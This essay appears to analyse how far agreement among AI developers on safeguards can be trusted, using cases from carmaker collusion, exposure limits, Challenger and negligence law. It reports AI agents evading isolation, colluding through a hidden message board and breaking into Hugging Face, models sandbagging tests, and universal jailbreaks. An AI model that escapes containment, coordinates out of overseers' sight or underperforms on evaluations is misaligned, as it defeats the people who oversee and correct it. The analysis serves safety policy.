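In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether a decision maker benefits from consulting a second biased expert after the first. They found that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, when a longer debate with rebuttals may even bring out the whole truth. Roughly speaking, a second company that also wants less testing has no reason to correct the first one's understatement of risk, whereas an adviser who wanted more testing would object.

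Krishna and Morgan's conclusion that a second expert with the same bias never helps is probably too strong for AI developers. Their model assumes that experts know the truth, but developers make honest mistakes, which a second developer may notice even if it has the same bias. Once a few developers have spoken, though, an observer would probably learn more from one adviser with the opposite bias, such as an insurer who would have to pay for an accident, than from another developer.

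### Rivals for customers, allies on rules

AI developers compete for customers, so their interests conflict over whose safeguards are better, but they are more alike over whether the usual level of safeguards is good enough. Suppose lawmakers are considering delaying all new models by six months to give developers time to improve their filters. A developer that testified that the industry's filters were inadequate would be arguing to delay its own model. It might also hesitate to expose a rival's flaw if its own filter had the same one.

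The developers' shared interest in light rules has limits. A rule that delays everyone equally hurts a company less than a pause it takes alone, because its rivals can't use the time to overtake it. A company that already spends heavily on safety might gain from a rule that forces others to spend as much. This is one reason a developer might sincerely support strict rules for the industry while declining to follow them alone, as Anthropic does with the second column of its table.

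The hopeful model, in which rivals expose each other, fits best when the question is how developers compare and outsiders can check the answer. For example, a developer that finds a way around a competitor's public filter can demonstrate it. The pessimistic model fits better when all the developers say their shared safeguards are enough, which is the claim that the argument from agreement relies on.

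### Carmakers that agreed not to clean better

In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The cars inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Removing more of them takes more AdBlue, which requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

The companies met regularly to discuss this technology. According to EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a business chamber's reprint of the Commission's announcement, they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each company could then stop worrying that a rival would clean exhaust better than the law required, which the Commission found they all had the technology to do. The collusion lasted from June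 2009 to October 2014, and the fines totaled €875 million.

If three rival carmakers agreed on the size of their tanks, the similarity of those tanks is not evidence that the size was right. Someone who saw the similar tanks in 2012 without knowing of an agreement might have concluded that it was, because any of the companies could have won customers by building a cleaner car.

The case is weaker evidence than it may seem. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* reports that all the companies acknowledged taking part but claimed they never carried out the agreement. That made no legal difference, because such an agreement is illegal even if nobody acts on it. CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion* reports that the carmakers also argued the smaller tanks were meant to make refilling convenient for customers. The Commission didn't determine whether the cars met emission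 standards, and it had no indication that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software some carmakers used to cheat in tests.

The case also gives some reason to trust competition. If a shared interest in smaller tanks had been enough to stop every carmaker from fitting a larger one, the companies would have had little need to coordinate. They presumably talked because each feared that another would fit a larger tank. AI developers who never discuss safeguards with each other would still fear that a rival might adopt a stronger one, so their agreement would be stronger evidence than the carmakers' was.

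Regulators treat only some cooperation as collusion. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department to the carmakers, lists joint work that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The carmakers could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, because this lets every bottle and pump fit every car. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more. They could also prepare a common position on future emissions laws, as long as they didn't use it to coordinate what they sold.

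The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring could set a minimum standard that leaves each company free to do better and to advertise that it does. But if the companies also agreed not to exceed that standard, they would remove the competition that makes their agreement informative. Rivals are also allowed to lobby together openly, so they can pursue a shared interest in lighter rules without meeting in secret.

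### Workplace limits that followed industry practice

Company incentives can also affect safety limits that expert committees set. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional association, publishes limits for chemicals in workplace air. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines them as conditions under which "nearly all workers" can be repeatedly exposed over a working lifetime without harm to their health. The US government has twice adopted almost the entire list as law, and West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden all drew on it for their own. Similar limits in these five countries would therefore mostly reflect one committee's work.

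In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) checked the limits against the studies the committee had cited. They looked for studies that reported both how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many had suffered an effect, such as eye irritation or lung damage. They did this for the 1976 and 1986 editions of the committee's documentation.

| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
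|---|---|---|
| Groups of people with usable data | 158 | 72 (at or below the limit only) |
| Share of people affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| Variation in the limits that reported exposures account for | 26% | 61% |
| Variation in the share affected that exposure relative to the limit accounts for | 0.5% | 17% |

About one person in six or seven suffered an effect at exposure limits meant to protect nearly everyone. For irritating chemicals in the 1976 edition of the limits, 93 out of 174 people did. The limits were only weakly related to how many people fell ill, but they closely followed the concentrations that researchers had measured, mostly in factories. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies behind it.

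Roach and Rappaport also compared what the committee wrote with what the original researchers found. For 21 of 28 chemicals, the researchers had already reported harmful or unpleasant effects below the limit. For example, the committee set a limit of 25 parts per million for benzene to prevent serious blood changes, but in one study, 6 of 47 workers who breathed an average of 18 parts per million had low haemoglobin. It set a limit of 50 parts per million for butyl alcohol, a level at which all ten volunteers in another study had felt pronounced throat irritation.

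They concluded that the limits probably reflected what the committee thought industry could achieve at the time. A former chairman of the committee had praised limits based on industrial experience as "realistic" because they avoided large safety margins and wasteful engineering. Companies also influenced the committee directly. Castleman and Ziem's *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988) found that unpublished corporate communications were important in setting limits for 104 substances and were the only documented basis for 15 of them.

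Differences in toxicity could explain why limits and exposures were correlated, but not why the committee set so many limits above the levels at which its own sources had reported symptoms. Factories control very toxic chemicals more tightly than mild ones, and a good committee would also give them lower limits, so limits and exposures would be correlated even if the committee cared only about health. Roach and Rappaport acknowledge that the committee's reasons are "a matter of conjecture". Many of the groups were also tiny, with a median of about ten people, and some of the effects were as minor as an unpleasant smell.

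An AI standards committee could easily make the same mistake without any corruption. If it asks leading developers what they do now and makes that the requirement, every leading developer will comply on the first day. The committee will have measured what was achievable, but outsiders may read this compliance as proof that the industry is safe.

### Safeguards measured against competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks explicitly measure risk against what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that developers increasingly estimate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. For example, a company might compare what an attacker could do with its model to what they could do with only a search engine. The brief describes this approach as generally sensible, but more recently some developers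 have used their competitors' models as the baseline, which lets them weaken their own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

The four best-known provisions differ in what they permit:

- Google. Version 3.0 of its framework allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its marginal risk with competitors', a provision that Stelling and colleagues couldn't find in version 2.0. The 2026 framework still reasons this way about both releases and security.
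- Meta. In the wording that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes from December 2025, Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it can't reduce the risk. A rival could lift this obligation by releasing an equally capable model.
- OpenAI. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. But OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.
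- Anthropic. The clause that would have let it match a less careful competitor also bound it to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Version 3 has no commitment to pause alone, so the company no longer needs a special exception to carry on when its rivals do.

The best argument for these provisions, and the one behind Google's, is that restraint by one company prevents little harm if attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that a fixed standard could handicap developers if others use weaker safeguards. If careful developers fell behind, the most capable models might come from less careful ones.

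The Forum concedes that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". Stelling and colleagues explain that when one developer lowers its safeguards, it also lowers the baseline for every developer that compares itself with it. Suppose each developer accepts a risk up to 10% higher than its competitors' average, and they all use the full allowance every year. After ten years, the risk is 2.6 times what it was, although no developer ever exceeded the average by more than 10%.

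OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective would prevent this endless slide, but it wouldn't necessarily keep safeguards strong. Suppose four developers' filters miss 1% of dangerous requests and a fifth developer releases a model whose filter misses 20%. The four could all let their miss rates rise to 19% and still be more protective than the fifth. Much would depend on how seriously they took the other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

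Developers can understate risk when each considers only the marginal risk of its own model. Suppose attackers have a 3% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe if they can use at least one of two equally helpful models, and a 1% chance if they can use neither. Each developer can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. Each model's marginal risk is then zero, even though the two together triple the chance of a catastrophe.

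This is mainly a collective action problem, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may need a way to coordinate. A company may be right to use a relative standard until one exists, but an observer shouldn't count its approval as a separate finding that the total risk is low.

### What makes companies admit problems

Liability is one of several forces that push companies towards candour, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has reason to find bad safeguards early. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If one worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a quarter of the cost, and outsiders who never agreed to the risk would bear the rest. This is also a reason for courts to be wary of an industry's own standards. Penalties for breaking promises can even encourage vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large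 developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Developers can most easily avoid such fines by promising very little.

Concern for reputation can similarly encourage or discourage openness about risk. Developers want customers and recruits to think them responsible, so they have reason to fear being caught understating it. But if newspapers criticise the company that reports a flaw and ignore the one that never looked for it, companies will learn not to look in order to protect their reputations.

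Employees may know about doubts that the company hasn't published, and some of them care more about safety than about the next release. Under the Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff could report violations anonymously, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. xAI's framework protects staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Such protections should make doubts less likely to stay hidden, though many employees own shares in their company and so have some of the same incentives as its managers.

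The carmakers' case suggests a stronger remedy. Daimler reported the collusion to the Commission and, EACCNY explains, avoided a fine of about €727 million under the Commission's leniency rules. Volkswagen cooperated later and received a 45% reduction, while BMW received no leniency and paid €373 million. The rules gave each company a strong reason to confess before the others, even though their interests had previously been aligned. AI developers have no comparable reward for being the first to report that a safeguard they all use doesn't work.

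Even so, developers took some costly steps in 2026 that amounted to admissions. OpenAI paused part of its training in August. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. Anthropic later paused the general release of its new advanced models. Outsiders should generally believe a company that gives up revenue because its safeguards aren't ready. With the figures used earlier, two independent admissions would lower a 50% chance that a safeguard is adequate to about 4%.

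These admissions weren't fully independent, since both companies were responding to a year of similar incidents. Some also came when the public already knew that something had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause came after it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, when carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend. A pause under that much pressure is weak evidence of how the company would act on a doubt that nobody else knew about. The shelved release is better evidence, because the company found the problem in its own tests before any customer had the model.

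Admissions also make a company's later approvals somewhat more believable. If OpenAI has dropped a release because of its own tests, it evidently doesn't hide every doubt. An observer who had assumed that it hides 95% of its doubts (the bottom row of the table) might lower that estimate to 80% or 50%. OpenAI's next verdict of "adequate" would then be slightly better evidence than its last, although a ratio of 1.27 is still weak.

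### Warnings that also serve the company

Many people suspect that AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also implies that the model is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. If a company calls for strict regulation, the resulting rules can burden smaller competitors that can't afford the paperwork, and a call for everyone to slow down suits whoever is ahead. A company might also blame a delay on safety when it actually lacks enough computers to serve a new model.

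If this suspicion is right, it weakens the claim that an admission always has a ratio of 5, which depends on companies never announcing doubts they don't have. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company would issue a warning for its own benefit whether or not the safeguard is adequate, and that otherwise it behaves as before. It then warns about 11.8% of adequate safeguards and 19% of inadequate ones, and the ratio falls from 5 to 1.6. A warning is still stronger evidence than one approval, but an observer who treated every warning as a reluctant admission would overreact.

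A warning can be both self-serving and true, and companies have better ways to seem impressive than cancelling a product. Suspicion of self-promotion applies most to general statements that AI is becoming dangerous, which are easy to make and reflect well on the speaker. It applies much less when a company identifies a specific fault in its own safeguards and gives outsiders the means to check. Anthropic's report that its monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack reflects badly on the company, so it should probably get close to full weight.

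## Agreement without feedback from outcomes

Honest developers with separate tests and separate advisers could still all misjudge a safeguard, because none of them has had the chance to learn from results. Agreement among three doctors on a diagnosis is trustworthy partly because doctors see whether their patients get better or worse. If a doctor keeps misreading the same rash, she and her colleagues see some of those patients come back. Mistakes in medicine tend to last when doctors rarely see the consequences.

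Outsiders also need outcomes, to measure how often a developer approves inadequate safeguards. The examples above assumed 30%. To find the real figure, someone would have to collect safeguards that later proved inadequate and count how many the developer had approved. For safeguards against catastrophes, each of those cases would be a catastrophe. Without such cases, the 30% is a guess, and so is any likelihood ratio that depends on it.

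### Two conditions for trusting experience

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were impressively good. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's judgment, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

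Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. In a fifteen-year study of long-term political forecasters, who meet neither condition, Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

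Experts can't easily tell from their own confidence whether they have met the conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He and Klein add that people tend to become overconfident when their evidence is flimsy but repetitive. Five developers whose similar tests have all come out well could easily be in this position.

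Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in a related one. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. A company's security staff may have years of experience keeping intruders out but almost none containing an AI model.

Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking people in a field which of their colleagues are experts, which is a kind of argument from agreement. But they also want evidence that the consensus reflects successful performance. A fire captain's reputation counts because other firefighters have seen the results of the captain's decisions.

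Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but their two conditions still matter when developers run tests and write long reports, because developers also have to judge how hard attackers will work, or how closely a test resembles real use. Engineers can know that a bridge will stand without having watched similar bridges collapse, because they can rely on well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a model will respond to an untried attack.

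### Which safeguards produce feedback

The main kinds of safeguard differ in how much their developers can learn from using them.

| Safeguard | What a developer can learn quickly | What it may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Whether the trained model lacks the dangerous knowledge | Whether an attacker filled the gap from another source |
| Refusal training and misuse filters | Which harmless requests they block, and which tricks users post online | Which harmful answers got through unreported |
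| Access controls | Which applicants used false papers | Which impostors passed |
| Protection of model weights | Which break-ins failed | Whether a careful thief succeeded |
| Isolation of test environments | Which escapes appear in the logs, if someone reads them | Which escapes left no record |

A filter against everyday misuse comes closest to meeting both conditions. People constantly try to get around it, and the developer can block a method and check within days whether it still works. The same filter meets neither condition well when it is meant to prevent a biological attack. An attacker might take a year to act on an answer, and investigators might never learn whether a model helped, or which one.

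A developer's own records can also mislead it, much as the physician's did. A log of blocked requests contains only successes, so it looks nearly the same whether the filter misses one dangerous request in ten or one in ten thousand. Telling these rates apart requires also sampling the requests that got through. Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. They attribute these gaps partly to how quickly developers build and release models, which leaves little time to collect systematic data.

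### What a clean record supports

A developer might reply that its safeguards have never let a catastrophe through. That is evidence in their favour, but weak evidence while the record is short. Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per developer-year, meaning one developer operating for one year. The chance of seeing none in T developer-years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

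The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T.

| Developer-years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the rate per developer-year | Time that twelve developers would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 months |
| 60 | 0.05 | 5 years |
| 300 | 0.01 | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 250 years |

Ten developer-years without a catastrophe aren't enough to rule out that each developer will cause one every three or four years on average. The true rate may be far lower, but anyone who thinks it is needs a reason beyond that record.

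A safeguard with a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe would get through ten developer-years without one 74% of the time, and a safeguard with a 0.1% risk would do so 99% of the time. A clean record over that period therefore favours the safer safeguard by a likelihood ratio of about 1.34. Someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely would end up only 57% confident that the safeguard was the safer one.

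Reaching even ten developer-years usually requires pooling several developers' records, which assumes that their models and safeguards are comparable. If twelve developers each have five clean years, the upper bound on their average rate is 0.05 a year, but the bound for any single developer, based on its own five years, is 0.6. If one careless developer ran a risk of 0.5 a year and the other eleven ran almost none, the average would be about 0.04, still below the pooled bound. Pooling also overstates the evidence when developers share a component, as Irregular's clients did.

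A year without incidents is weaker evidence that a safeguard works if nobody tried to cause harm during that year. Even a bad lock has a perfect record if no burglar has tried it. Outsiders rarely know how many capable attackers have seriously tried to misuse a model, so they can't tell how much of the model's record is due to the safeguard.

Models also change so quickly that much of the record soon goes out of date. If twelve developers each replace their main model and its filters every six months, they accumulate only six developer-years with each generation, and the bound is 0.5. An observer should discount the older years but not discard them, since developers carry over safeguards and lessons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to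 manage risk.

One of the institute's tests shows how abruptly a record can lose its value. AISI built a simulated company network with hardened defences and asked AI models to take control of its most sensitive part. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Anyone who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's results might have concluded that the network was safe from AI models.

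The result doesn't mean that these models could break into any well-defended company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But developers rely on networks of this general kind to protect model weights, and a developer could easily have years of experience with attackers weaker than the ones it is about to face.

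### Warnings that NASA survived

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found an eroded O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to accept this damage. She argues that the managers and engineers weren't knowingly breaking their own rules. Each time a booster came back with a damaged ring, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and classified the risk as acceptable. The next shuttle landed safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

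The safe landings were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If the joint had a 1 in 50 chance of destroying a shuttle, each flight would land safely 98% of the time, so a safe landing had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02 in favour of a sound joint. The 24 landings before Challenger together had a ratio of about 1.6. The method used above puts the upper bound on the loss rate at about 12% after 24 flights without a loss. The eroded rings were more informative, because the designers hadn't expected any erosion.

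The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a loss rate of about 1 in 68 flights.

People also missed a pattern in the warnings. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The discussion focused on the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The commission later added the flights without damage. Only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, compared with all 4 at 63°F or below, and Challenger launched at about 36°F.

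In the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's account gives too much weight to culture and too little to power. On the night before the launch, some engineers hadn't accepted the risk. NASA managers challenged their recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

If Perrow is right, the launch is a better example of pressure to approve than of missing feedback. But the two explanations probably apply to different periods. Pressure from above accounts for much of what happened on the last night, while Vaughan better explains why engineers had approved so many earlier flights with a joint they knew was eroding. The combination is a concern for anyone who relies on agreement among AI developers, because a group that has had several warnings without an accident may find it easier to dismiss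 the member who finally objects.

### Tests in place of outcomes

Developers can't wait 250 years, so they need substitutes for outcomes. One is adversarial testing, in which testers pose as attackers and try to make a safeguard fail. They can produce the kind of failure in an afternoon that might otherwise take years to discover.

AISI has done this with systems from several leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes finding a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. A safeguard that an expert can defeat may still be adequate, because slowing attackers down can keep risk below a tolerance. Some safeguards have become much better at slowing attackers. When AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat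 those in the first system and more than seven hours to defeat those in the second.

Progress has been uneven, and some recent systems still failed against simple, widely available techniques. AISI thinks how well a system holds up mostly depends on how much effort the company puts into its defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

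*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a more direct comparison. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the tests, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

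All four companies could have ticked "deployment mitigations", so a count of shared practices would have missed the difference that the test found. The test doesn't prove that the two strongest systems are adequate, because a serious criminal group could afford $14,000. With more time, AISI might also have bypassed their safeguards, as it had with every system in its own report.

Testing can provide statistical evidence much sooner. If 3,000 attempts to get past a filter all fail, the formula for a clean record puts the upper bound on the success rate at 1 in 1,000, and an automated system could make those attempts in a few days. But this assumes the attempts resemble the ones the filter will face. A real attacker looks for an approach that works and then keeps using it, rather than picking approaches at random, so a filter that stops 99.9% of a tester's attempts may stop none of her attempts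 after she finds it.

Unlike bridges, some AI models can also deliberately do worse on a test. AISI found that they can do so when told to, and that this can be hard to detect. AISI hadn't caught any model doing so unprompted. If one did, its developer would conclude that the model needed weaker safeguards than it does.

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task compared with other resources. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of about 54% in the model group, with a range of 41% to 66%.

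That is a large effect, though writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. AISI says that novices with access to a model have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more motivated novices might use the model more and also do better regardless of it.

A trial like this mainly shows how much a developer needs a safeguard. To find out whether the safeguard works, researchers could add a third group that uses the same model with its filters on. If that group did no better than the internet group, the filters would have removed the advantage, at least for novices who don't know how to get around them.

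### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure of isolation that OpenAI couldn't overlook. It came after several warnings, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report on the incident:

- In May, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for each other in an internal software service. By 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team observed both kinds of behaviour at around this time.
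- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents overloaded the software service and it went down. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They blocked the route the agents had used and resumed evaluations on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents found another way to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

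As at NASA, people at OpenAI found a fault, dealt with it and carried on. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an OpenAI employee who said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch them. Each patch may have been sensible, but every escape was also evidence that the next model might find an unknown hole, and patching the last one did not address that risk.

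The people in charge also lacked part of the evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for a similar problem at NASA, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps anyone from seeing all the warnings together.

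The break-in led OpenAI to change its safety practices. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company used its August pause to restrict internet access across its research systems and expand its use of automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, whereas in June they let the evaluation continue.

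OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it isn't strong evidence about the next incident, because the company used lessons from this one to improve its detection of the same behaviour.

After agents acted against real people during one of AISI's own tests that summer, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI responded by tightening internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its evaluations. It then resumed most of its work.

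A good incident review can reveal causes that a count of failures can't. OpenAI's investigators found that no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that had a very long time to work on a seemingly impossible problem were more likely to look for a way out. Other developers can check whether they are creating the same conditions, even if their software is completely different.

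The outside review had a narrower scope. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The researchers could therefore examine how the agents behaved during the attack, but they could not independently examine how staff had handled two months of warnings, which matters more for deciding how far to trust the company's judgment.

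### How much small failures reveal

Developers could fairly reply that small failures are common and give them plenty of feedback. Airlines have few crashes to learn from and have become very safe partly by studying near misses. AI developers can do the same with jailbreaks and minor escapes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

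The reply is largely right about filters against everyday misuse and about many faults in test environments. Both kinds of failure happen often and have recognisable causes. If several developers had each corrected hundreds of them and then agreed that one design was best, their agreement would deserve a good deal of trust.

They would learn more if people reported failures more reliably. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and dependable way to tell the company. US congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained to the Indian Express that reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face was still voluntary. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risk.

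Small failures are much less informative about rare, severe harms. The yearly rate of catastrophes from a leaky filter is the number of leaks per year times the chance that a leak causes a catastrophe. If a developer records 200 leaks in a year, all harmless, the upper bound on that chance is 3/200, or 1.5%. Multiplying this by 200 leaks gives an upper bound of 3 catastrophes a year, which is the same bound the developer would get from a year without a catastrophe if it hadn't counted leaks.

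The developer can still use the leaks to reduce the risk of a catastrophe without knowing how large that risk is. If it halves the number of leaks, and the remaining ones are no more dangerous than before, it halves the risk. But the remaining leaks may well be more dangerous, because amateurs publish their tricks and developers fix those first, while well-funded attackers keep theirs secret. The number of known leaks could then fall by 90% with hardly any change in the risk.

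Some severe harms might occur without smaller failures beforehand. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights has strong reasons to hide the theft, and it may need to succeed only once. Fixing thousands of jailbreaks teaches a developer a lot about jailbreaks but gives it little practice at judging whether its security would stop such a theft.

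## How courts and statutes treat industry custom

Companies and professionals sued over an injury often reply that everyone in their business does the same thing. Courts have been considering that defense since the nineteenth century, so they have long experience weighing an industry's agreement about safety. Most of these cases concern negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. American courts generally treat industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do, as evidence of reasonable care but don't let it settle the question.

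### Three rulings on custom

In *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), a conductor had ordered a brakeman named Behymer to climb onto ice-covered freight cars and release the brakes. The engine pulled the cars forward and stopped suddenly, Behymer's trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railway wanted its liability to depend on whether it had handled the train in "the usual and ordinary way", but the trial judge asked the jury whether it had used ordinary care. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that what people usually do "may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. Jolting a train on an icy day could therefore be negligent even if every railway did it.

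In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand applied this idea to a new technology, radio. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and the next day a gale sank the last barge in each tow. The government had broadcast forecasts of strengthening winds, but the captains' own radios didn't work, and the tug company hadn't supplied any. Four other tugs had taken shelter, at least three of them after hearing forecasts. Hand held the tug company liable. He wrote that an entire trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them too.

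Hand's famous passage went further than the case required. He found "no custom at all" about radios, because some tugs had them and some didn't, so he didn't have to overrule a whole industry. The trial judge, Coxe, had heard one captain testify that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and concluded that the practice was almost universal (*The T.J. Hooper*, 1931). Coxe was counting tugs with radios on board, but many of those radios belonged to the captains, and Hand noted that only one company supplied them. The tug company had therefore fallen below custom if the custom was to have a working radio on board, but not if the custom was for the owner to provide one. AI safeguards present the same difficulty, since nearly every developer has a misuse filter but far fewer have one that withstands expert attack.

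Hand also relied on agreement among the captains who took shelter. He remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence of what impartial experts thought at the time. But he acknowledged that the later captains had partly followed the first, and those who testified had heard similar forecasts. Their four decisions were therefore weaker evidence than four independent ones. They were still good evidence, because each captain lost time by taking shelter and had no reason to do so if he thought the sea was safe.

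The Washington Supreme Court went further in 1974. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. They first tested her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her field of vision. One of the doctors thought she had probably had it for ten years or more. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease, compared with 2% or 3% of older patients. Justice Hunter (1974) held in *Helling v. Carey* that the doctors were negligent anyway, because the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap.

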